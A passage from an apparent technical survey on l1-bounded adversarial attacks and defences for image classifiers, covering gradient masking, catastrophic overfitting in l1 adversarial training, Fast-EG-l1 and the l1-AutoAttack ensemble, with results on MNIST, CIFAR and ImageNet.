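or the same with a threshold of 0.7. Most MNIST pixels are black background with a value of 0. An l∞ attacker can raise them only to 0.3, which never activates these filters, so the loss stays smooth and PGD can follow it. An l1 attacker can raise a background pixel all the way to 1, well past the threshold, but the filter's slope is zero until the pixel reaches 0.3. The gradient gives no sign of what lies beyond. This is especially harmful for SLIDE, which uses the size of the gradient to choose which pixels to change. Gradient-free attacks simply try the larger change and see whether it works.

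The networks trained on all three norms learned the same filters. For the one trained on the worst example, the best l2 gradient attack left 71.8% accuracy, and adding the Boundary Attack lowered this to 56.0%. Under l1, the two gradient attacks separately left 72.1% and 70.0%, and the three l1 attacks together left 62.6%. The network scored 52.4% across all norms, compared with the 71.8% possible if one network could match the three specialists. Masking explains only part of this shortfall, because the network also has to resist three kinds of change at once.

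On CIFAR-10, the corresponding network trained on l1 and l∞ attacks showed no such reversal. Its accuracy was 63.1% under SLIDE and 83.4% under the Pointwise Attack. But this is weak evidence against masking, because the Pointwise Attack is a poor l1 attack. In Croce and Hein's tests, the Square Attack left accuracy 7.9 to 29.6 points lower than the Pointwise Attack did on all twelve networks.

The MNIST results also show why training can favour masking. Against l2 PGD, the l∞-trained network kept 78.1% accuracy, compared with 74.7% for the network trained on l2 PGD. The l2-trained network could have reached a lower training loss by learning the threshold filters, and Tramèr and Boneh were surprised that it learned genuine robustness instead. When training includes l∞ attacks, the filters help against those attacks and also hide the l1 and l2 adversarial examples from the gradient.

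Vivek and Babu attribute gradient masking to single-step training and argue that the small steps of iterative attacks prevent it. The MNIST networks are a counterexample, since they mask gradients even though their training used 40 steps of PGD for l∞ and 100 for l1 and l2. Tramèr and Boneh suggest training on gradient-free attacks or extending provable defences to several norms, but expect both to be resource-intensive.

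## When l1 adversarial training learns to defeat its own attack

Adversarial training can fail more completely than it did on the masked MNIST networks. In catastrophic overfitting, a network still resists the attack that generates its training examples but loses nearly all resistance to a stronger attack.

### The failure in single-step training

Wong, Rice and Kolter described the problem in 2020 for l∞ training with the single-step attack FGSM. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) gives a typical case on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. Around epoch 13, accuracy against FGSM suddenly rose on both training and test images, while accuracy against ten-step PGD collapsed on the test images. Training with a single step of DeepFool, another gradient attack, failed in the same way.

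After catastrophic overfitting, a network does well on both its training images and new ones, as long as the attack is the one used in training. This differs from ordinary overfitting, in which a network does well on its training images but poorly on new ones.

Adding random noise to the attack reduces the risk without extra computation. However, *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) notes that even N-FGSM, which uses this idea, fails at larger perturbation budgets. A multi-step attack such as PGD is harder for the model to defeat but takes more computation, and for l1, taking more steps has not been enough.

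### A collapse with a ten-step attack

Croce and Hein trained a CIFAR-10 network on examples from ten-step SLIDE, with ε = 12 and the default update fraction k = 0.01, which changes about 31 coordinates per step. They tracked its accuracy over 30 epochs under ten-step SLIDE and 100-step l1-APGD. At first the network resisted both attacks. Around iteration 4,000, its accuracy dropped to nearly 0% under l1-APGD but stayed high under SLIDE. Another network, trained with ten-step l1-APGD, remained robust to both.

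An evaluator who used only SLIDE would have had no reason to doubt the first network and could have published it as robust. Its accuracy under SLIDE was high on both training and test images, so the standard check for overfitting would not have revealed a problem. The SLIDE score was a valid upper bound on robust accuracy, but the true value was close to zero.

Running the same attack for longer does not necessarily expose the failure. Maini and colleagues had earlier trained a CIFAR-10 network with 50 steps of their own l1 PGD attack and tested it with 100 steps and ten random restarts. It kept 69.1% accuracy. Under the gradient-free Pointwise Attack it kept 8.4%. The table compares it with their other networks at ε = 12:

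| Trained on | Unaltered images | l1 PGD | Salt and pepper | Pointwise Attack | All l1 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l1 | 73.3% | 69.1% | 35.5% | 8.4% | 7.9% |
| l2 | 90.2% | 49.2% | 74.2% | 62.4% | 46.6% |
| l∞ | 83.3% | 16.5% | 63.4% | 49.6% | 16.0% |
| All three (worst) | 81.0% | 39.5% | 75.2% | 63.3% | 39.4% |
| All three (average) | 84.6% | 54.0% | 80.7% | 77.0% | 54.0% |
| All three (steepest step) | 81.1% | 53.4% | 73.9% | 69.7% | 53.0% |

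The l1-trained network would have ranked first by 15 points if l1 PGD had been the only attack, but it came last under all the l1 attacks combined. Even salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, fooled it far more often than PGD did. On the other five networks, PGD was much stronger than both gradient-free attacks. PGD also lowered the l1-trained network's accuracy by only 4.2 points compared with unaltered images, while the others lost at least 27.

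l1 adversarial training can avoid this failure. On MNIST, with a perturbation budget of 10, Maini and colleagues' l1-trained network kept 74.6% accuracy under l1 PGD, 89.1% under the Pointwise Attack and 70.0% under all l1 attacks combined.

*Towards Defending Multiple Adversarial Perturbations via Gated Batch Normalization* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar gap on CIFAR-10. Its l1-trained network kept 70.3% accuracy under l1 PGD but only 22.4% under the gradient attack B&B. Part of this gap comes from a weak PGD attack, which left even an undefended network with 31.7% accuracy, compared with 0% under B&B. The PGD attack took 50 steps with a step size of 0.05. If that is the total movement per step, an attack starting from the original image could use at most 2.5 of its budget of 12.

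A weak attack probably does not explain the whole gap, though. On eight other networks with some form of adversarial training, PGD and B&B differed by at most 9.5 points, compared with 47.9 on the l1-trained network.

In both studies, the networks with the best l1 robustness had trained on several norms at once. The l2 and l∞ attacks plausibly helped by exposing the networks to a wider range of perturbations than l1 PGD produced.

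### Denser steps and adaptive steps

Croce and Hein prevented the collapse by raising SLIDE's update fraction to k = 0.05, which changes about 154 coordinates per step, but the resulting network was only about 50% robust. They attribute the low robustness to a weaker training attack, since denser steps usually weakened SLIDE in their tests. However, denser steps made SLIDE slightly stronger against their own l1-trained network, so the cause remains uncertain.

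Training with ten-step l1-APGD worked better. The network kept 59.7% accuracy against the combination of EAD, ALMA, SLIDE, B&B and the Pointwise Attack. Croce and Hein used the single-radius version of l1-APGD, starting at k = 0.05. In a run this short, the number of coordinates the attack changes can differ from step to step and from image to image.

The first step of this attack has the same density as the SLIDE setting that prevented the collapse. The dense first step may therefore keep training stable, while the sparser later steps make the attack stronger. Croce and Hein did not test the two effects separately.

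### Following the Euclidean gradient

Ten attack steps per batch make training slow. In 2023, Jiang, Liu and colleagues, in *Towards Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training against l1 Bounded Adversarial Attacks*, proposed a single-step method called Fast-EG-l1. (EG stands for Euclidean geometry.) It does not select coordinates at all. Instead, it moves every coordinate in proportion to its gradient, as an l2 attack would, and then projects the result onto an l1-ball:

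$$\Delta \leftarrow \Pi_{\epsilon_{\text{train}}}\!\left(\Delta + \alpha\, \frac{\nabla L}{\|\nabla L\|_2}\right), \qquad \alpha = \sqrt{\epsilon}, \quad \epsilon_{\text{train}} = 2\epsilon$$

Here Δ is the perturbation and Π is the projection onto the l1-ball of radius $\epsilon_{\text{train}}$. For ε = 12, the step has an l2 length of 3.46 and the training budget is 24.

The step length $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ is also the largest l2 norm that a valid change can have. No coordinate can move by more than 1, so squaring a movement never makes it larger:

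$$\|\Delta\|_2^2 = \sum_i \Delta_i^2 \;\le\; \sum_i |\Delta_i| \;\le\; \epsilon$$

A change of 1 in each of twelve coordinates reaches this limit.

The projection can still make the perturbation sparse, and the training budget ε determines how sparse. Suppose the perturbation starts at zero, the gradient is (4, 2, 2, 1) and ε = 1. Dividing the gradient by its l2 norm of 5 gives a step of (0.8, 0.4, 0.4, 0.2), which sums to 1.8. To reduce the sum to 1, the projection subtracts 0.2 from each coordinate, leaving (0.6, 0.2, 0.2, 0). With a budget of 2, the projection leaves the step unchanged, so all four coordinates move. A larger training budget therefore gives the network denser examples as well as larger ones.

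Jiang and colleagues compared Fast-EG-l1 with l1-APGD training and several other fast methods on CIFAR-10. They measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack at ε = 12:

| Training method | Robust accuracy | Training time (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| l1-APGD | 55.77% | 2.58 |
| Fast-EG-l1 | 50.27% | 0.67 |
| NuAT | 48.35% | 1.01 |
| ATTA | 46.57% | 0.67 |
| N-FGSM | 44.21% | 0.65 |
| Grad-Align | 36.38% | 1.52 |
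| FGSM with a random start | 36.29% | 0.76 |
| AdaAT | 31.84% | 0.88 |

Training with Fast-EG-l1 took about a quarter as long as with l1-APGD, but robust accuracy was 5.5 points lower. On CIFAR-100 at ε = 6, Fast-EG-l1 reached 38.03%, compared with 42.18% for l1-APGD training. On ImageNet100, a 100-class version of ImageNet, it reached 46.74% at ε = 72 after 22 hours of training, compared with 45.82% for NuAT after 29 hours.

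The doubled budget accounts for much of the method's success. Jiang and colleagues varied it on CIFAR-10 while keeping the test budget at 12:

| Training budget | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ε | 69.70% | 38.15% |
| 1.5ε | 78.35% | 48.85% |
| 2ε | 76.14% | 50.27% |
| 2.5ε | 72.77% | 49.63% |
| 3ε | 70.05% | 48.10% |

Training at the test budget gave the lowest robust accuracy and also the lowest accuracy on unaltered images. This is unusual, because a larger training budget normally reduces accuracy on unaltered images, as it did here from 1.5ε upwards. The single-step attack at ε may therefore have made training somewhat unstable, as well as being weak.

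With a training budget of ε, Fast-EG-l1 would have ranked below NuAT, ATTA and N-FGSM. The comparison does not show whether doubling the budget would help those methods as much.

### Does the network overfit to one sparsity?

Croce and Hein suggest that SLIDE's adversarial examples all have a similar sparsity, so training on them misses much of the threat model. l1-APGD adapts the sparsity to each image and so covers more of it. They say they have no final explanation.

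Several results are consistent with l1 adversarial training overfitting to its own attack. Croce and Hein report that Tramèr and Boneh had already seen overfitting with a fixed k, and had recommended random sparsity levels and 20 steps instead. Tramèr and Boneh's l1-trained CIFAR-10 network kept 66.2% accuracy at the smaller budget of 7.8, but l1-APGD did not yet exist to test it. The success of training on several norms is also consistent with this explanation, because l2 and l∞ attacks produce much denser changes.

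Varying k is neither necessary nor always sufficient to avoid the collapse. SLIDE with k = 0.05 also uses a fixed update fraction, yet it avoided the collapse. The l1-trained network of Maini and colleagues collapsed even though their attack drew a new number of coordinates at every step. However, that number was always between 5 and 20, so the updates were sparser than with SLIDE's default of 31. Maini and colleagues also used a larger budget than Tramèr and Boneh, which may have made the failure more likely, as larger budgets do in l∞ training.

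The density of the training perturbations may therefore matter more than their variety. Jiang and colleagues found l1 training more likely to suffer catastrophic overfitting than l2 or l∞ training, and they link this to coordinate descent, which updates only the coordinates with the largest gradients. They argue that this strongly favours sparse perturbations, so the network overfits to them and becomes vulnerable to denser ones. Fast-EG-l1 avoids the failure without coordinate descent, which supports their explanation, but it also uses a larger budget.

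The network of Maini and colleagues fits this pattern less well. The attacks that revealed its weakness, salt and pepper and the Pointwise Attack, change only a few pixels by large amounts. Their perturbations are probably sparser than those used in training, since an attack that changes up to 20 coordinates per step can change as many as 1,000 in 50 steps. The network was therefore also vulnerable to very sparse changes.

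Another possibility is that the network learns to place its largest gradients on coordinates that matter little to its decision. An attack that moves only those coordinates then wastes its budget. A denser step is less vulnerable because it also moves coordinates with smaller gradients. This would explain why random black and white pixels fooled the network of Maini and colleagues more often than PGD did.

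Such a network masks its gradients against one kind of attack, but other gradient attacks can still succeed. l1-APGD used gradients to break the SLIDE-trained network, and B&B used them to fool the network of Liu and colleagues on most images. Two gradient-based l2 attacks reduced the accuracy of Maini and colleagues' l1-trained network to 0.1% at an l2 budget of 0.5.

Research on sparse attacks under l0, which limits the number of changed positions but not the size of each change, gives this idea some support. Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025), in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, attribute catastrophic overfitting in single-step l0 training to poor choices of where to perturb the image. They also found a more jagged loss surface in l0 training than in l1, l2 or l∞ training, so the same cause may be weaker under l1.

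*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) offers a related explanation for FGSM training under l∞: overfitting occurs when the gradient becomes concentrated in a few coordinates. FGSM moves every coordinate by the same amount, which plausibly suits such a gradient poorly. The paper's method instead adapts the norm of the step to how widely the gradient is spread, and it prevented overfitting in every configuration tested at 8/255. The step in Fast-EG-l1 also depends on the gradient's spread.

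Neither study tested multi-step l1 training, so the cause of the SLIDE collapse remains unsettled. l1-APGD differs from SLIDE in projection and step size as well as sparsity, and Croce and Hein did not vary these separately during training. They also did not compare which coordinates the two attacks changed on the collapsed network. That comparison could show whether SLIDE was changing the wrong coordinates or the network had become robust only to perturbations of a certain sparsity.

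### How robust l1-trained networks are

Croce and Hein tested their network and three others with l1 training on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images at ε = 12. They used l1-AutoAttack, an ensemble built around l1-APGD, and the five other attacks named above:

| Training | Unaltered images | l1-AutoAttack | Five other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| l1-APGD | 87.1% | 60.3% | 59.7% |
| All three norms (generated noise) | 82.0% | 51.9% | 51.8% |
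| All three norms (average loss) | 84.6% | 46.8% | 47.3% |
| All three norms (steepest step) | 82.1% | 46.5% | 46.8% |

The l1-APGD network had the highest accuracy in every column, but it was trained to resist only one norm. It was a ResNet-18, a smaller network than the one trained with generated noise.

On this network, the five other attacks left robust accuracy 0.6 points lower than l1-AutoAttack did. Croce and Hein suspect slight overfitting to l1-APGD, since both the training and the ensemble used it. The evidence is weak, because the difference is only six images and the five attacks together used more than twice as much computation as l1-AutoAttack. The five attacks also beat l1-AutoAttack by 0.7 points on an l∞-trained network that had never trained on l1-APGD examples. At ε = 8, both sets of attacks left the l1-APGD network with 70.6% robust accuracy. Any overfitting is therefore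 much smaller than the SLIDE collapse.

In 2021, Croce and Hein described this as the most robust network they knew of for ε = 12. The 55.77% that Jiang and colleagues reported for l1-APGD training comes from a separately trained network and a separate test, so comparing the two scores does not show which training recipe is better. Later methods may have scored higher than both.

Liu and colleagues had reported 57.7% robust accuracy for a network with gated batch normalization, which uses separate normalization statistics for each kind of perturbation. They tested it with the weak l1 PGD attack described above and with B&B. Accuracy was 58.5% under PGD alone and 69.1% under B&B. This was the only one of their eleven networks on which B&B was the weaker attack. The gates may have made the gradients less useful to B&B, although Liu and colleagues also attacked the gates directly and found no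 loss of robustness. The 57.7% figure is probably a loose upper bound, because one attack was weak and the other may have been hindered by masked gradients.

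## Combining attacks: l1-AutoAttack

Running more attacks on a network makes it less likely that they all miss the same adversarial examples, provided the attacks differ enough. Croce and Hein therefore built l1-AutoAttack as an ensemble of four attacks. Its settings are fixed, so an evaluator can run it on any network without tuning.

### Scoring each image by every attack

An ensemble counts an image as robust only if every attack fails on it. Write $R_a$ for the set of test images that the network still classifies correctly after attack a. The images that survive all m attacks are the overlap of these sets, which cannot be larger than the smallest of them:

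$$|R_1 \cap R_2 \cap \dots \cap R_m| \;\le\; \min_a |R_a|$$

Adding an attack can therefore only lower the score or leave it unchanged. The score remains an upper bound on true robustness.

Suppose a network classifies five images correctly before any attack, and the four attacks have these results:

| Image | l1-APGD, cross-entropy | l1-APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square Attack | Robust? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
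| A | fails | fails | fails | fails | yes |
| B | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds | fails | no |
| C | fails | succeeds | fails | fails | no |
| D | fails | fails | fails | succeeds | no |
| E | succeeds | fails | succeeds | fails | no |
| Robust accuracy | 60% | 60% | 60% | 80% | 20% |

No single attack brings the score below 60%, but the ensemble brings it to 20%. The Square Attack is the weakest of the four, yet without it image D would count as robust. FAB succeeds on the same two images as the first attack, so removing it would not change the ensemble's score. An attack improves the ensemble only if it breaks images that the others miss.

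### Different attacks and repeated attacks

Rerunning an attack changes only its random starting point. This can help if the first run started badly, but the new run keeps the same loss and step rules, including any weaknesses they have. When Croce and Hein built the original AutoAttack for l2 and l∞, they gave two reasons for combining different attacks: an attack that usually works can fail badly on a particular network, and two attacks with similar scores can succeed on different images.

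In tests on 49 networks, each of the four attacks did much worse than the best one on at least one network. The largest gap was almost 12 points for APGD with targeted DLR, 59 for FAB, 70 for the Square Attack and 89 for APGD with cross-entropy. The ensemble found a lower robust accuracy than the published figure for 48 of the networks, by more than 10 points for 13 of them.

On the remaining network, the published figure was 0.03 points lower than AutoAttack's. The network's designers had used PGD with 200 iterations and 180 restarts, or 36,000 iterations per image, while AutoAttack used 1,900 gradient iterations and 5,000 queries. Repeating one attack can therefore match a varied ensemble on some networks, but it takes much more computation.

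Under l1, repeating an attack and adding runs with a second loss both lowered measured robust accuracy. On an l2-trained network by Augustin and colleagues, one run of l1-APGD with cross-entropy left 37.1% robust accuracy, and five runs left 34.7%. Five runs with targeted DLR left 34.5%, and the two sets of runs together left 31.1%. Of the 1,000 test images, 34 were misclassified only in the cross-entropy runs and 36 only in the DLR runs. Across all twelve networks in the l1 tests, adding the DLR runs lowered robust accuracy by 0.5 to 5.0 points. Five more cross-entropy runs might also have lowered it, so these figures do not isolate the benefit of the second loss.

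### The four members

l1-AutoAttack gives each attack a fixed budget per image:

| Attack | Information used | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| l1-APGD with cross-entropy | gradients | 5 runs of 100 iterations |
| l1-APGD with targeted DLR | gradients | 5 runs of 100 iterations |
| Targeted FAB | gradients | 9 target classes, 100 iterations each |
| l1-Square Attack | logits only | 5,000 queries |

Both l1-APGD attacks use the multi-radius version. l1-AutoAttack includes the DLR loss because, unlike cross-entropy, it does not depend on the scale of the logits. On CIFAR-10, nine target classes cover every wrong class. On datasets with more classes, FAB targets the nine wrong classes with the highest logits on the original image.

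### How FAB works

*Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduces FAB, an attack designed to find the smallest change that alters a network's decision. The evaluator then checks whether this change is within the budget ε, so a single run gives a score for every ε.

For a correct class c and a target class t, each iteration works as follows:

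1. Approximate the boundary between the two classes by a hyperplane, using the logits and gradients at the current image $x^{(i)}$. The hyperplane contains the points u for which

$$z_t - z_c + \langle \nabla z_t - \nabla z_c,\; u - x^{(i)} \rangle = 0$$

2. Find the nearest point of the hyperplane inside the pixel box, once from the current image and once from the original.
3. Lengthen both moves slightly (by 5% on CIFAR-10) to help cross the real boundary, and take a weighted average of the two results. The result that starts from the original has a weight of at most 0.1, which is enough to keep the search near the original image.
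4. If the network misclassifies the new point, store it if it is the closest adversarial example so far. Then move a tenth of the way back towards the original and continue.

After the last iteration, three quick search steps along the line to the original try to shorten the best change further.

For l1, the second step uses the same greedy rule as the steepest step inside the box, but it stops when the predicted logit gap closes. Suppose that for the earlier image (0.9, 0.5, 0.2), the logit difference has gradient (5, 3, 2) and the target logit is 1.7 below the correct one. The first coordinate can rise by only 0.1, which closes 0.5 of the gap. The second closes the remaining 1.2 by rising 0.4, for a total change of 0.5. Without the box, the first coordinate alone could close the gap by rising 0.34.

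Untargeted FAB computes the gradients of all the logits to find the nearest boundary. Targeted FAB fixes a target class and computes only the gradient of one logit difference, so the amount of computation does not grow with the number of classes.

Multiplying all the logits by a constant does not move the hyperplane, so FAB is immune to masking by large logits. Croce and Hein demonstrated this on a CIFAR-10 network by Pang and colleagues, with an l∞ budget of 8/255. PGD with cross-entropy left 90.2% robust accuracy at both step sizes they tried. After they divided the logits by a million, it left 12.9% at one step size and 2.5% at the other. FAB left 0.3% on the original network. But FAB still needs gradients that describe the nearby boundary, and it barely affected the k-winners-take-all network.

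In its first l1 tests, FAB with 100 restarts reduced average robust accuracy to 29.5% over six MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks at five budgets each, compared with 49.5% for PGD with SLIDE's type of step. The comparison probably exaggerates FAB's advantage, because on CIFAR-10 that PGD attack changed 10% of the coordinates at each step, a setting that made SLIDE much weaker on most networks in later tests.

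### How the Square Attack changed for l1

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, introduced a random search for l2 and l∞ that changes square patches of the image. Croce and Hein adapted the l2 version to l1. Each query tests one new candidate:

1. Choose two square windows of equal size at random positions.
2. Remove the current changes in the second window. Give the budget this frees, plus any unused budget, to the first window.
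3. Combine the first window's existing changes with a fixed pattern whose sign is random for each colour channel.
4. Multiply the whole perturbation by 3 and project the result exactly onto the allowed region.
5. Keep the candidate if it reduces the gap between the correct logit and the largest wrong one.

The windows shrink on a fixed schedule, so the search begins with large patches and ends with small ones.

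Tripling the perturbation makes it sparser, much as the later projections do in multi-radius l1-APGD. Suppose ten coordinates change by 0.6 and sixty by 0.1, for a total of 12, and each coordinate can change by at most 0.9. Tripling gives changes of 1.8 and 0.3. The projection subtracts 0.25 from each and caps the strong changes at 0.9, leaving the weak ones at 0.05. The total is still 12, but the ten strong changes account for 75% of it, up from 50%.

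Croce and Hein also compared the Square Attack with ZO-ADMM, a gradient-free method designed to minimize the size of the change to the input. They had to adapt its l2 version because no l1 code was available. With 5,000 queries each, the Square Attack left robust accuracy 12.9 to 58.3 points lower than ZO-ADMM did on all twelve networks. ZO-ADMM usually found adversarial examples but could not shrink the changes enough to fit within the l1 budget.

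### The rival attacks

Croce and Hein tested l1-AutoAttack against five existing attacks: SLIDE and the four described here.

EAD, by Chen and colleagues (2018), minimizes a weighted sum of a misclassification loss, the l1 norm of the change to the input and the squared l2 norm of that change. It runs the whole attack nine times, using binary search to find a good weight for the loss. Sharma and Chen used EAD to attack the l∞-trained MNIST network.

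ALMA, by Rony and colleagues (2020), also looks for a small change that alters the decision. It uses an augmented Lagrangian, a method that turns the requirement of a wrong decision into a penalty and adjusts the penalty's weight during the run, so no separate search for the weight is needed.

Brendel and Bethge's boundary attack, or B&B (2019), starts from an image that the network assigns to a different class from the original image. It finds the decision boundary between the two images, then uses gradients to move along the boundary towards the original. The standard version starts from random noise, but it crashed when the noise did not change the network's decision, so Croce and Hein started it from CIFAR-100 images instead.

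Schott and colleagues (2019) designed the Pointwise Attack for l0, but l1 studies have often used it as a gradient-free check. It starts from a misclassified noisy image and resets coordinates to their original values one at a time, as long as the image stays misclassified.

### Results on twelve CIFAR-10 networks

Of the twelve networks, one was trained with l1-APGD, three for all three norms, three for l2 and five for l∞. The l∞ group included the k-winners-take-all defence and two networks that used self-supervised learning, which needs no labels. These two came from *Adversarial Momentum-Contrastive Pre-Training* (Xu and Yang, 2020) and *Adversarial Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Kim, Tack and Hwang, 2020).

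At ε = 12, l1-APGD with cross-entropy beat the five other attacks on every network except the k-winners-take-all defence. Each attack had 100 iterations, except EAD, which had nine times as many. l1-APGD led the next-best attack by 3.8 to 5.3 points on the seven other networks trained for l2 or l∞. The choice of attack mattered least on the four networks with l1 training, where the lead was only 0.5 to 1.4 points.

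Croce and Hein then gave the rivals more computation. SLIDE and B&B had ten restarts of 100 iterations, ALMA had 1,000 iterations, and EAD had 1,000 for each of its nine search steps. The table compares l1-AutoAttack with the pooled rivals, which count an image as robust only if all five fail on it:

| Network | Pooled rivals, ε = 12 | l1-AutoAttack, ε = 12 | Pooled rivals, ε = 8 | l1-AutoAttack, ε = 8 |
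|---|---|---|---|---|
| l1-APGD | 59.7% | 60.3% | 70.6% | 70.6% |
| All three norms (generated noise) | 51.8% | 51.9% | 60.6% | 60.6% |
| All three norms (average loss) | 47.3% | 46.8% | 61.3% | 60.3% |
| All three norms (steepest step) | 46.8% | 46.5% | 58.2% | 58.2% |
| l2 (Augustin) | 31.9% | 31.0% | 52.0% | 50.7% |
| l2 (Engstrom) | 27.1% | 26.9% | 45.9% | 44.2% |
| l2 (Rice) | 23.7% | 24.0% | 44.1% | 42.9% |
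| l∞ (k-winners-take-all) | 20.2% | 16.9% | 27.9% | 22.4% |
| l∞ (Kim and colleagues) | 15.1% | 15.1% | 31.4% | 30.1% |
| l∞ (Carmon) | 8.5% | 8.3% | 22.6% | 21.1% |
| l∞ (Xu and Yang) | 6.9% | 7.6% | 21.6% | 21.0% |
| l∞ (Engstrom) | 5.1% | 4.9% | 16.4% | 16.0% |

At ε = 12, l1-AutoAttack gave lower robust accuracy on seven networks, tied on one and gave higher accuracy on four. At ε = 8, it gave lower robust accuracy on nine and tied on three.

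Each competing attack overstated robust accuracy by more than 10 points on at least one network, relative to l1-AutoAttack. B&B came closest to matching the ensemble. At ε = 12, the robust accuracy it reported was at most 2.2 points higher than the ensemble's on every network except the k-winners-take-all defence, where it was 42.4 points higher. B&B was slightly stronger than the ensemble on the l1-APGD-trained network, reducing robust accuracy to 59.9% compared with 60.3%.

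### What each member contributes

Croce and Hein also published the score of each member at ε = 12. Five of the twelve networks show the range:

| Network | Cross-entropy | Targeted DLR | Both l1-APGD attacks | FAB | Square Attack | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l1-APGD | 60.8% | 60.8% | 60.3% | 65.9% | 71.8% | 60.3% |
| All three norms (generated noise) | 54.2% | 52.0% | 51.9% | 54.7% | 62.8% | 51.9% |
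| l2 (Augustin) | 34.7% | 34.5% | 31.1% | 42.4% | 56.8% | 31.0% |
| l∞ (k-winners-take-all) | 32.2% | 33.4% | 27.2% | 78.6% | 20.2% | 16.9% |
| l∞ (Engstrom) | 6.1% | 6.7% | 4.9% | 13.0% | 28.0% | 4.9% |

On eleven of the twelve networks, FAB and the Square Attack together lowered the score by at most 0.3 points beyond what the two l1-APGD attacks achieved. On the twelfth, the k-winners-take-all defence, they lowered it by 10.3 points. FAB broke only eight of the 1,000 images on this network, so at least 9.5 of those points came from the Square Attack alone.

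The Square Attack is therefore worth including because it helps a great deal when gradients fail, even though it adds almost nothing on most networks. The case for FAB is weaker in these tests, since it never lowered the ensemble's score by more than 0.8 points. FAB could still matter on other networks, as it was the strongest member on several networks in the l∞ tests of the original AutoAttack.

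### Published scores measured again

Five of the networks already had published l1 scores, which Croce and Hein compared with their own at ε = 12:

| Network | Published | l1-AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| All three norms (average loss) | 54.0% | 46.8% |
| All three norms (steepest step) | 53.0% | 46.5% |
| All three norms (generated noise) | 55.0% | 51.9% |
| Xu and Yang | 59.63% | 7.6% |
| Kim and colleagues | 81.18% | 15.1% |

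Such a comparison is fair only if the budgets and networks match. Maini and colleagues trained the first two networks and also used ε = 12 and 1,000 test images. They ran three l1 attacks with ten restarts each, which was fairly thorough for its time, and adding a single run of SLIDE would have changed little.

The paper on the generated-noise network gives a budget of 2000/255, or about 7.8, but the network's designers told Croce and Hein that the 55.0% was for ε = 12, so that comparison is also valid.

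The 52-point drop for Xu and Yang was also measured at a matching budget. Their figure came from a single l1 attack, PGD with 50 steps of size 1.2, on a network trained only for l∞. The existing SLIDE attack was enough to produce most of the drop, leaving 18.2% robust accuracy after one run in Croce and Hein's tests. When Xu and Yang added SLIDE in a later version of their paper, it left a similar network with 27.8% robust accuracy, compared with 59.9% under PGD.

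Croce and Hein used the same budget as Kim and colleagues but tested a different network. They could not obtain the original for privacy reasons, so they trained a copy with the published code. The copy classified 81.9% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 91.3% for the original. The 66-point difference therefore cannot be attributed to the attack alone.

### Larger datasets and running time

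Croce and Hein repeated the comparison on CIFAR-100 with ε = 12 and on ImageNet with ε = 60. They did not run the Pointwise Attack on ImageNet because it does not scale to large images.

| Network | Pooled rivals | l1-AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, l2-trained | 12.7% | 12.1% |
| CIFAR-100, l∞-trained | 2.9% | 3.1% |
| ImageNet, l2-trained | 40.3% | 40.5% |
| ImageNet, l∞-trained | 5.8% | 4.4% |

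The ensemble did up to 1.4 points better on two networks and 0.2 points worse on each of the other two. On the l2-trained ImageNet network, B&B alone matched the pooled score of the competing attacks.

But B&B is much slower. For 100 iterations on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, ALMA took about 25 seconds, l1-APGD 27, FAB 32, EAD 105 (with its nine search steps) and B&B 149. On ImageNet, l1-APGD took 254 seconds and B&B 3,612.

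An ensemble can also save time by running each attack only on the images that earlier attacks failed to break. The final score stays the same because, under the per-image rule, one successful attack is enough to count an image as not robust.

### Objections to a fixed ensemble

Croce and Hein chose the constants in l1-AutoAttack, selected the test networks and ran the rival attacks, so the comparison could favour their own method. Several details reduce this concern. They used the rivals' existing code where it was available, gave the five rivals more than twice the ensemble's total computation, and tuned SLIDE for ImageNet. They gave B&B ten short runs after finding that these worked much better than its default of one long run. They kept the budgets for FAB and the Square Attack from the original AutoAttack, and used the same l1-APGD constants on three datasets. But in tests by Shirian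 and colleagues, SLIDE beat l1-APGD on a vision transformer, which shows that those constants do not suit every network.

Rival attacks sometimes outperform l1-AutoAttack, but by at most 0.7 points, or seven images in 1,000, on any of the sixteen networks. At ε = 12, l1-AutoAttack and the rivals rank the twelve CIFAR-10 networks in the same order. At ε = 8, the rankings differ only in the order of the networks trained on generated noise and on the average loss, which score within a point of each other under either method. Small differences still matter when two defences have similar scores, so an evaluator comparing them can add the rivals to the ensemble, which can only tighten the bound.

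The most serious problem is that designers of new defences know exactly which attacks their networks will face, because the settings are fixed to stop evaluators from choosing a weak attack. They may build a defence around those attacks, or train many versions and publish the one with the highest score, which favours networks that happen to defeat the ensemble. Using several kinds of attack makes overfitting harder, because a defence has to defeat all of them on the same image. But if the defence's gradients are useless, only the Square Attack is left to test it, and on networks with useful gradients that attack is far weaker than l1-APGD.

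Croce and Hein adapted the original AutoAttack to test randomised networks by averaging 20 gradients for each APGD step and leaving out FAB, whose adversarial examples lie so close to the decision boundary that a small random variation can undo them. All twelve CIFAR-10 networks in the l1 comparison were deterministic. Croce and Hein recommended the original ensemble as a "minimal test" for new defences, to which evaluators can add attacks designed for the specific defence.

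## Evaluating a particular defence step by step

l1-AutoAttack gives an evaluator a reasonable first score for a new defence, but a high score may only mean that its four attacks do not suit that defence. Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen defences from three leading machine learning conferences. The designers of nearly all of them had tried an attack made for their own defence. Tramèr and colleagues still lowered the accuracy of all thirteen, using only known techniques. The original AutoAttack covered four of the same defences, and on two of them it succeeded only partly where their attacks succeeded completely. It also cannot run directly on defences that reject suspicious images instead of classifying them.

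They sum up the problem in an informal theorem that for any attack, someone can build a fragile defence that stops it. They therefore treat standard attacks as a sanity check and expect the main evidence to come from defence-specific attacks, which target the way a defence works.

### Settings to check first

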